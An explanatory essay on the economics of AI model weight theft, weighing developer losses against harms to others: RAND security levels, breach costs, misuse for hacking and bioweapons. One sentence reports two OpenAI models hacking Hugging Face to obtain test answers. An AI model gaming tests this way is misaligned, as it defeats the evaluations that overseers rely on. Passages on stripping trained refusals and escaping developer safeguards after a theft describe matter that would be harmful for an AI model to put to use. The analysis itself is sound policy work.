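# The gap between what a developer loses when its AI model weights are stolen and what society loses

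## What are weight theft, private loss and social cost?

An AI model such as Claude or GPT is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model. Weight theft means copying a developer's unreleased weights without permission, either by breaking in from outside or through an insider.

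Such a theft can hurt people other than the developer. The developer may lose customers and a technical lead that it paid for. But a thief might also use the model for crime or pass it on to others, and a rival who obtains it might intensify the race between AI developers. Those harms fall on people who had no say in how well the developer guarded the weights. Economists expect a firm that bears only part of a harm to spend too little on preventing it. Whether this holds for model weights depends on the size of each loss and how much protection extra security spending would buy.

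### What a copy of the weights is worth

Training an AI model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights are the product of all the data, computing power and engineering improvements that went into the model. RAND put the cost of running a finished model in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone with a copy of the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the plan for how the weights fit together), which it may be possible to infer from the weights.

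A thief can also avoid most of the developer's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, filter the models' inputs and outputs, and monitor use so they can close the accounts of people who misuse them. The filters and monitoring run on separate software, which the thief doesn't get and has no reason to rebuild. The trained refusals come with the weights, but further training can remove them, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The developer can fix a flaw for every user of its own service at once, but it can't fix the stolen copy.

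Thieves still face some limits. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests work. A criminal group that has to rent computing power is therefore in a weaker position than a state with its own data centres.

### Theft, distillation and open release

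Weight theft is easily confused with distillation, in which a copier sends the original model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Distillation transfers some of the original's abilities but not its weights, as in the distillation campaigns of 2026. The copier has to pay to train the new model, which may be worse than the original. RAND's study includes such mimicry among the threats to weights, but it is better to treat the two separately when calculating losses, because money spent protecting the weights, even if it secured them perfectly, would do little to prevent distillation.

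Other developers publish their weights on purpose, as Meta has done with its Llama models, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba with R1 and Qwen, and OpenAI with gpt-oss. Like a theft, an open release cannot be undone. Hosting sites can take the file down, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies.

Stolen models differ from openly released ones in how they were prepared and how many people can get them. Before a release, a developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data and test how the model behaves with its safeguards removed. OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss and reported that deliberately corrupted versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. A developer has less reason to take these precautions with a model it plans to keep on its own servers. Closed models are also more capable on average, as Bengio and colleagues note, so a theft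 can give malicious actors stronger capabilities than a typical release does. On the other hand, a released model is available to everyone, while a thief may keep the copy to itself, as a state seeking an advantage over other states has good reason to do.

### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The year before, RAND had judged that leading models of the day had leaked irretrievably at least once, and arguably twice. The cases were a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. The two findings are compatible because Bengio and colleagues distinguish theft from leakage, writing of "theft or leakage". The leaks show that a developer can permanently lose control of its weights without a proven break-in.

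AI developers have secrets other than weights, and most known cases involve those. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* contrasts weights, which are a single digital artifact, with research ideas, which are spread across source code, documents and people's memories and can sometimes be passed on in a short conversation. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* describes an early case, though OpenAI had not confirmed the details at the time.

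Several incidents in 2026 could be mistaken for weight theft. In April an online group gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. The group reportedly had use of the model, which Anthropic can cut off, rather than a copy, which it cannot. One person interviewed by Fortune (2026) concluded that China must have got in as well, but this was a guess based on how easily the group had done so. In July, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026), two OpenAI models hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to get the answers to a test, not to steal weights.

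The two criminal cases are about trade secrets and conversations. In August a federal judge threw out part of the conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge acquitted Ding of espionage but upheld the conviction for stealing trade secrets, calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). In October prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly recording, or trying to record, conversations. The complaint alleges that the engineer hid a recorder in an executive conference room (summarised in Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). No court has yet tested the allegation.

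How reassuring this record is depends on the thief. If someone posted a leading closed model on the internet, people would probably notice, so the lack of such cases is fair evidence that they are rare. But if a state copied the weights and kept quiet, the developer might never find out, because the original would still be in place. Many of the national security experts whom RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. We can therefore learn little about theft by states from the record. The record also contains no accounting of the damage from a confirmed theft, so any estimate of the losses has to be indirect.

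### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, grades a developer's protection by the strongest attacker it is likely to stop. Attackers differ so much that it makes little sense to call a developer simply "secure". The scale's terms are now in common use, and the 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes the name of its target from them.

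| Level | Attacks it is meant to stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | Skilled individuals; capable groups that are not trying very hard |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
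| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations that the top states can run more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

The levels are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL3. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the class of attacker its level covers. For SL5, RAND requires only that one could plausibly claim this, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach that level. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about state attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

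RAND states that the scale does not determine how much protection a given model needs. Higher levels cost money, and from SL4 upwards they also substantially reduce productivity and convenience. Deciding whether a level is worthwhile requires estimating the losses from a theft and who would bear them.

### Counting the losses

Pollution is the usual example of a cost that a firm leaves to others. An imaginary factory keeps a tank of solvent beside a river, and the tank bursts. The factory loses $2 million in solvent and repairs. While it is shut, some customers buy from a competitor, which costs the factory another $1 million in profit and earns the competitor the same amount. Downstream, the spill kills the fish and a town has to clean its drinking water. That damage comes to $9 million, and the factory pays none of it.

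The factory's private loss is everything that it loses itself, here $3 million. The $9 million is the external cost: harm that falls on other people and for which the factory does not pay. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality. The $1 million in profit is a transfer, because one party's loss is another's equal gain and the total does not change. The social cost is what remains when everyone's gains and losses are added up:

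social cost = private loss + external cost − transfers

For the spill, that is 3 + 9 − 1, or $11 million. One measure of the gap is the external-cost ratio, γ, which is the external cost divided by the private loss. For the spill, γ is 3.

Suppose a court then makes the factory pay its neighbours $4 million. The private loss rises to $7 million, the external cost falls to $5 million, and γ drops from 3 to about 0.7. The social cost is still $11 million, because the payment does not restore the fish. But a factory that expects to pay has more reason to buy a better tank beforehand.

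In a weight theft, the developer's private loss is the sales it loses plus any damages and fines it pays. If criminals use the stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear an external cost. If a rival uses the weights to win the developer's customers, the profit that shifts to the rival is a transfer. This definition of social cost counts everyone in the world. A US official concerned with the American economy would get a higher figure, because they would count an American developer's loss but not a Chinese rival's gain.

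The social cost of a theft includes only its marginal harm, which is the harm beyond what people could have done anyway with open-weight models or the models rivals were about to build. That harm may be small, since Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. But they also warn, in discussing open releases, that small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

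A developer underinvests in security if it spends less than the amount that minimizes the sum of its security costs and the expected social cost of theft (the probability of a theft times its social cost). Spending that amount can still leave some risk. Similarly, no sensible factory builds a tank that could survive anything, because at some point the extra steel costs more than the spills it prevents. A successful theft therefore doesn't prove that a developer underinvested, and neither does a failure to reach SL5.

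### The argument in three steps

The case for thinking that developers underinvest is short. Each step can fail, and each needs its own test.

1. *Others bear much of the harm.* This is a claim about size, and it fails if a theft adds little to what open models and rival developers already make possible. Transfers matter here as well. If they exceed the external cost, the social cost is smaller than the private loss, and a developer that looks only at its own books has reason to spend too much.

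2. *The developer weighs mainly its own loss.* RAND observes that companies write their own threat models, which is reasonable while they answer only for their own finances and less so when a breach would hurt the public. But a company may take in outsiders' losses through the fear of lawsuits or a ruined reputation, or because its staff care about them. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and some of these tie stronger security to more dangerous abilities. Most such commitments are voluntary, so they show an intention more clearly than they show spending.

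3. *So the developer buys too little protection.* Even if others bear most of the harm and the developer ignores it, this need not follow. The developer's own loss might be large enough to justify every measure that works. Or the next million dollars might barely slow down a determined state, in which case society would not want the developer to spend it either. Many practitioners do believe in a shortfall. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, and call for public money for security measures that single companies "cannot justify commercially". That is informed opinion without a measurement behind it, and three of the paper's authors work for a firm that sells security services to AI developers, as the paper discloses. Some of the shortfall may also have a cause other than incentives: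 governments hold classified intelligence about attackers that a company cannot buy at any price.

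## What does the developer lose?

Even a developer that cared only about its own finances would protect its weights if losing them would hurt the company enough. That harm depends on who takes the weights, what they do with them and whether anyone finds out.

### The parts of the loss

The most obvious loss is sales. A thief could offer the stolen model to the developer's customers at a lower price, or build products on it without having paid to train it. The developer loses the profit on those sales rather than the full revenue, because serving fewer customers takes less computing power.

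A theft can also shorten the developer's lead. While its model is ahead, a developer can charge more and attract customers who want the best. A rival with the weights might study the model, train its own model on the stolen model's answers, or use it to speed up research. The developer would then lose its lead sooner, even if the rival never sold the stolen model. This loss overlaps with the loss of customers to a rival that does sell it, so an estimate shouldn't count the same customer twice.

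The developer also has to pay for its response to the theft. It has to find out how the thief got in and replace passwords and keys, and it may have to rebuild its systems and pause training during this work. It doesn't have to train the stolen model again.

Customers may also lose trust. Many give the developer their own code and documents, and they may doubt that a company that couldn't protect its own weights can protect their data. Anthropic has described similar damage from a different cause, its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. In its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before first selling shares to the public, it warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Customers might also demand extra protection in their contracts.

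Finally, customers, shareholders or victims of misuse may sue, and governments may intervene. A government order can cost more than a fine. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended all customers' access and restored it after the department lifted the restrictions, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), a summary of what the S-1 contains about China. Zhou doesn't link the restrictions to a theft, but a government alarmed by one could use the same power. Cloud computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order.

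Most of these costs arise only if the developer or the public learns of the theft. A developer that never discovers it pays no investigators and faces no lawsuits, though it may still lose part of its lead.

### What keeps the loss down

After a theft, the developer still has a copy of the weights and can go on selling access to the model. The thief would struggle to compete. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post on thieves' possible motives, Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia has too few AI chips and too small an operation to match OpenAI's prices. Even if the thief took an unreleased model, Banerjee expects that the developer would release its best model and serve it more cheaply than the thief could.

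A thief that sold access would also expose itself to detection. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to give a distinctive response to a secret phrase, then type the phrase into a suspicious service to see whether it runs on the stolen weights. Being caught could harm a state's diplomatic relations, so it may prefer to use the model secretly for spying, weapons research or its own AI programme, and never approach the developer's customers. Such a theft might greatly harm other people while barely affecting the developer's sales.

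The weights also contain only part of what the developer knows. Banerjee writes that they reveal the model's architecture but not much else about how the developer made it. However, Banerjee adds that a thief who can reach the weights has probably taken many of the research secrets too.

Customers pay for more than the model. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was bringing in $2.5 billion a year and had 54% of the business market for AI coding, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note from before the company went public. Business customers had built the tool into their systems for testing and releasing software and for complying with regulations, and PitchBook thought that swapping in another model wouldn't displace it. PitchBook also noted that open-weight models were narrowing the gap on benchmarks but didn't offer the integration and support that keep large customers.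 A thief with a copy of the weights would also lack that integration and support.

Models also age quickly. PitchBook's analysts estimate that a model loses half its benchmark lead in six to 12 months. Anthropic said in June 2026 that many other companies might have models as capable as its Mythos class within six to 12 months (Askayo, 2026, *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*). A model stolen late in its life is therefore one that rivals were about to match anyway.

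A little arithmetic gives a sense of how much the timing matters. Suppose that being ahead earns a developer an extra profit of *p* dollars a month when it releases a model, and that this extra profit halves every *h* months. Added up over time, the lead is worth

value of the lead = *p* × *h* / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × *p* × *h*

If *p* is $1 billion, the lead is worth about $8.7 billion with a half-life of six months and $17.3 billion with a half-life of 12. A theft that wiped out the whole lead would cost the developer that much on release day, and $4.3 billion or $12.2 billion six months later. The $1 billion is invented, and PitchBook's half-life applies to benchmark scores rather than profits. Profits may last longer than a benchmark lead because customers are slow to switch, but a theft would then also take fewer customers away.

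### Abilities already leak through distillation

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber-defence agency CISA warned that six AI companies based in China had carried out distillation on an industrial scale. The companies had targeted Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

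People disagree about how much of this is wrongdoing. An open letter that Willison (2026) quoted the month before described distillation as "a widely used technique" and urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate methods with misappropriation. Anthropic didn't sign the letter, and its S-1 treats distillation through large numbers of automated queries as one of several ways others try to copy its models.

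Distillation reduces the extra loss from a weight theft. Suppose a rival would be nine months behind the developer if it copied nothing, but is four months behind because it has distilled the developer's model. If it then steals the weights and catches up completely, the developer loses four months of its lead to the theft rather than nine.

Anthropic's sales suggest that a developer can survive a good deal of copying. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the quarter before. The agencies issued their warning during that quarter. The evidence is weak because nobody knows how much Anthropic would have sold without the distillation, and because a theft would give a rival the whole model rather than an imitation.

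### What breaches have cost other companies

Nobody has measured the cost of a confirmed weight theft, so the nearest evidence comes from ordinary breaches. Romanosky (2016) used a private database compiled by the firm Advisen to study more than 12,000 cyber events affecting US companies, including data breaches, privacy violations and phishing. A typical incident cost less than $200,000, which was about what the company spent on IT security in a year and only 0.4% of its estimated annual revenue.

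Schneier (2016) concluded in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* that it often makes business sense to spend too little on security and pay for the breaches. Romanosky told Insurance Journal (2016) that a breach may be bad for its victims but doesn't change how the company behaves. One of the higher estimates, from a 2014 Ponemon Institute survey of 314 companies in 10 countries, put the cost of a breach at $3.5 million, which would still be trivial for a leading AI developer.

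At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $67 billion a year. Applying Romanosky's 0.4% to that revenue gives about $270 million, a larger but still modest figure.

There are good reasons to doubt that this percentage applies to weights. Many incidents in the sample exposed information about customers or employees, which doesn't make a company's product less valuable. Stealing weights can, because the weights are the product. The theft of a leading model would also be an extreme incident, and typical incidents are a poor guide to extreme ones. And measuring the cost against this year's revenue makes little sense for a company whose investors are mainly paying for profits they expect years from now. One difference points to a lower cost, however. If a thief takes only the weights, the developer has no exposed customers to notify or compensate.

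Share prices can reflect some losses that these cost studies miss. Researchers compare how a company's shares move in the days around news of a breach with how they would be expected to move given the rest of the market. The difference is an estimate of everything investors expect the breach to cost the company, including fines and lost future sales, so adding those items separately would count them twice. Such evidence hardly exists for AI developers, though. Anthropic was the first major AI lab to sell shares to the public, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and its shares began trading only on 19 November 2026. The method also can't measure losses from a theft that investors never hear about.

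### Why the loss could still be large

Leading AI developers are worth so much that even a small percentage fall in their value is a large sum. Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). If news of a theft lowered that value by 1%, shareholders would lose $13 billion, almost 50 times the $270 million suggested by Romanosky's percentage.

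The exact valuation depends on how one counts the shares. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, the stock opened that morning at $111.50, which briefly put the company's value above $2 trillion. That implies more shares than Bhuiyan's figure does, and with the larger number, a 1% fall from the closing price would be about $17 billion. Even at the $965 billion valuation from a May funding round, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), 1% was nearly $10 billion.

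A theft could affect future models as well as the stolen one. As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A stolen model that was good at AI research could help a rival use AI to improve AI first. Banerjee gives the example of a model, used only inside OpenAI, that makes AI research five times faster. Stealing it would speed up the thief's research too. The damage to the developer would then grow over time, unlike the damage from losing an ordinary product, which fades as the product ages.

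The weak point in this case is the assumed 1% fall. Investors in Anthropic are also paying for its staff, customers, future models and access to computing power, and a thief who copies one model takes none of these. But a 1% fall would not be unusual. When the third-quarter revenue came out, prediction markets lowered their estimate of Anthropic's value by about 4%, according to Mowshowitz. On the first day of trading, the shares fell 13% between the opening and the close. If disappointing growth can cost shareholders tens of billions of dollars, a widely reported theft of the company's best model could plausibly cost them $10 billion. Because prices move this much anyway, it would be hard to tell how much of a fall the theft had caused.

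### What Anthropic tells investors

In its S-1, filed in October 2026, Anthropic describes its model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. It says that others have tried to copy, distil, extract or reverse-engineer its models and may keep trying. According to Zhou's summary, these attempts could make Anthropic's products less distinctive and let competitors launch their own at lower cost, both of which would reduce Anthropic's profits. The summary also says that others might reproduce the models' abilities without the safety controls, which could raise national security concerns. Much of that harm would fall on people outside the company, but Anthropic warns that failing to keep foreign states away from its technology, or even seeming to fail, could bring it regulatory action, a damaged reputation and lost business.

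These warnings describe what could happen, but not how likely or expensive it would be. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the 335-page filing is about risks. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that such long lists are common. Listing theft as a risk is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic expects to lose much from it.

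A better clue is Anthropic's disclosure that it delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). In the earlier example of a lead worth $1 billion a month, releasing the model a month late would cost almost $1 billion. Anthropic's real cost may have been quite different, but the company is unlikely to have accepted such a delay if it saw theft as a minor problem. Part of its reason may have been the harm that a theft would do to others, since its directors have a legal duty to consider the public as well as shareholders.

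### A developer that would lose $10 billion

A hypothetical developer expects to lose $10 billion if someone steals the weights of its best model. This figure is used in later calculations as an illustration and is not an estimate for any real company. It is an average over different kinds of theft, because the developer can't know in advance who will succeed. For example, half of all thefts might stay secret and cost the developer nothing, while the other half cost it $20 billion each.

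A company with Anthropic's finances could survive a $10 billion loss, though it would be serious. That amount is less than 1% of Anthropic's value at the close of its first day of trading and about 8% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says the company has on hand. It is also about 15% of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The developer would have to lose more than 15% of its sales for a year to lose $10 billion through sales alone, because lower computing costs would offset part of the lost revenue.

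The developer's actual loss could be far below the $10 billion estimate, especially if the thief is a state that keeps quiet, or far above it if a rival uses the model to overtake the developer permanently. The estimate includes damages and fines, as well as some profit that the developer would lose but rivals would gain.

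## What harm can misuse and further spread do to others?

The $10 billion in that example excludes most of the harm a thief might do to other people by misusing the model or by letting the weights spread to someone else who misuses it.

### Misuse out of the developer's sight

People already misuse AI models through developers' ordinary services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group, which the company links to Russia, that used Claude to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

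People can therefore misuse a model without stealing its weights, but a theft takes away the developer's power to stop them. Anthropic disrupted both operations and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. One of the criminals had stolen a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider can cancel a stolen key, but it can't see or block what someone does with a stolen copy of the model, so it can't warn the next victim.

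A thief escapes the developer's filters and may also be able to reverse precautions taken during training. Anthropic removed some material from its training data to make its models less dangerous, but it said in a February 2026 risk report that a sophisticated thief could plausibly undo the removal with further training.

A developer may hold back a model it could sell because it also has to think about lawsuits, regulators and its reputation. In August Anthropic disclosed a powerful internal model called Model 2 and said it had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders could get such a model only by stealing it, so its theft would add more to what attackers can do than the theft of a model already on sale.

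A thief gains less by escaping a developer's safeguards if those safeguards already have gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for 11 months up to April 2026, Anthropic did not run its biological-weapons filters on contractors' conversations with its models. Still, Anthropic had hired these people and could review their conversations afterwards. If its weights were stolen, it could not choose who used them or review those users' conversations.

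### Why nobody can recall a copy

Stolen weights may spread beyond the first thief. Banerjee suggests that a thief might sell them to other states, perhaps for $100 million or more, or that activists might publish them because they believe AI should be open. Someone could also steal the weights from the thief, whose security may be no better than the developer's.

More holders mean more chances of a leak. If each of *n* holders has a probability *q* of losing control of its copy in a given year, and the leaks are independent, then

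chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 5%, an invented figure, the chance is 5% for one holder and 40% for ten. Once somebody publishes the file, nobody can count the holders, let alone reduce their number. Even a thief who returned its copy couldn't prove that it had kept no others.

An early leak does more harm than a late one because models become outdated. A copy leaked in the first month gives people abilities that society hasn't had time to prepare for.

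Anthropic considered the possibility that a thief would make a stolen model widely available and that terrorists would then use it. The company thought this unlikely, partly because the thief would have to do it without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. This argument is reasonable if the thief runs the model on a website, but weaker if people have already downloaded the weights, because shutting down the source would not remove their copies.

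Spread also makes a developer's defenses against ordinary criminals less reassuring. Anthropic believed its security made theft difficult for most attackers, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. A gang that could not break into Anthropic might still buy the weights from someone who had stolen them.

### Evidence on hacking

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had used the model to find thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it. The model found nearly all the flaws in a published sample without human guidance.

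The company feared severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security if such abilities reached people who wouldn't use them safely, and it expected the abilities to spread before long. It therefore gave the model first to firms such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. A theft during those months would have cancelled the head start, and theft can do this harm even if every rival catches up within a year.

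A month after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, early fears about hacking were starting to look overstated, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). But Anthropic had given the model mainly to people who were trying to protect software, so that month is weak evidence of what a thief would have done with it.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, treats finding a flaw separately from exploiting it. An attacker has to do both, and exploiting a flaw means working out how to use it to break in or cause damage. Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and estimated that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since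 early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement in simulated attacks that take many steps. The model completed the whole attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record in April was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if people had spent as much on searching. When the maintainers of curl tried the model on their widely used and heavily checked software, it found one minor flaw and raised four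 false alarms.

A thief may gain more from a stolen model's ability to exploit known software flaws than from its ability to find new ones. Software makers publish fixes all the time, and anyone can study a fix to learn what flaw it repairs. Computers stay open to attack until their owners install it. If a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack within hours, owners have less time to install the fix. Epoch AI concluded that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, people would probably have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks. Hospitals and schools with few technical staff would find this hardest, and they have no say in how an AI developer guards its weights.

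How long a thief would keep this advantage is disputed. By late June, Uren (2026) was already arguing in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that openly released models had made the debate about restricting Mythos irrelevant.

### Evidence on biological weapons

The best experiment on whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory found little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers, so the AI group had something close to what a thief would have.

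Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. People in the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from a 26% reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

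AI seems to help more with written plans than with laboratory work. Anthropic ran a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63% on average, against 25% for those with only the internet, though every plan contained critical failures. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models can already guide motivated users towards such weapons. This is compatible with the laboratory result, because a model can give useful guidance to people who still lack the practical skill to follow it.

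The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have since built stronger ones. Anthropic treats a later model, Claude Opus 5, as having reached its threshold for "non-novel" weapons but not its higher threshold for novel ones. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says a model meets the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A model meets the higher threshold if it can replace scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. The policy lists theft of the weights as one way people could gain this help.

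A developer can treat a model as having crossed a threshold without having shown that it has. In February Anthropic said that its more capable models might meet the lower threshold, but that it was highly uncertain whether they did. It applied stronger protections because it couldn't rule the danger out. No comparable laboratory trial has yet shown that a beginner can succeed with the newer models.

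The American radio station WDBO reported in September that Anthropic had found unnamed users attempting research that could have led to biological weapons. Terrorists have rarely used such weapons, and past attacks caused limited casualties, so the expected harm from a theft depends heavily on a small change in the probability of a very large disaster. Anthropic argues that even a modest increase in that probability should be a high priority, because robust defences are hard to build and there may be no early warning. Protecting a population against a new disease also takes longer than sending out a software fix, which a company can do overnight.

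### What different thieves would do

A state that keeps its copy private would probably use it for spying, surveillance or weapons research. The victims would be dissidents, foreign officials and companies whose secrets the state wants. Anthropic has argued that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry, and the same reasoning applies to a stolen model. A leading state already employs skilled hackers and scientists, so the model would mostly let it do more of what it does now. It would gain less ability than an amateur would, but it has many more ways to use the model.

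A state that shares the weights with allies or armed groups could cause wider harm. The recipients may have no strong AI model and few experts, so each gains more from the copy than the thief did. They may also guard it less carefully.

To make money, a criminal group could use the model for fraud and extortion, or rent out access to it. Selling the file is less attractive because every buyer becomes a possible competitor. The ShinyHunters cases suggest that the group could also demand a ransom from the developer and threaten to publish the weights if the developer refuses. A group that makes such threats has a reason to carry one out occasionally, so that later victims believe it. Criminals might therefore be more likely than a state to release the weights to everyone.

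A state that steals weights has good reasons to keep them secret. Publishing them would give away its advantage and reveal the theft, and Banerjee points out that the developer might then tighten its security so much that the state couldn't steal the next model. A state is therefore unlikely to publish stolen weights deliberately, at least while the model is still ahead of what others have.

A state that steals model weights may want to keep them secret, but that doesn't protect the people it targets, and states can lose secrets they want to keep. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Within weeks, the WannaCry attack used one of them to lock computers around the world, including in British hospitals. A state could lose control of stolen weights in the same way.

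A state that wants to hide its theft is less likely to spread the model in the fastest and widest way, but it could still spread the model's abilities more slowly. It might let its own AI companies distil the stolen model and release the results as their own work. The developer would struggle to tell this apart from ordinary distillation through its public service.

### Computing power limits some harms more than others

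Anyone who steals a model's weights still has to pay to run them. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could make theft less valuable if training stops growing and developers instead improve models by letting them use more computing power on each task, for example to reason for longer. A thief would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay the growing cost of running the model. At the scale on which leading developers serve their models, running costs would be much larger than training costs.

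Ord's rule of thumb is that using ten times as much computing power on a task improves results about as much as using five times as much in training. By that rule, a thief who can use only a hundredth of the developer's computing power per task gets results like those of a model trained with about one twenty-fifth as much computing power. Performance would drop most on tasks that reward long reasoning, such as mathematics and programming.

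This argument depends on how developers use their computing power. If they use it during training to produce better data for the next model, much of the improvement ends up in the weights, and a thief gets it without paying. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that more computing power in initial training was also still improving models. Running costs therefore reduce the value of stolen weights by less than Ord's scenario implies.

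Anthropic's prices give a rough idea of what a thief would spend to run a stolen model. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. The British tests of simulated attacks allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, which would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at those prices. A gang that extorts large companies could afford that for a promising target. Attacking a thousand targets would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million. A small group might pay more than Anthropic's prices because it couldn't run the model as efficiently.

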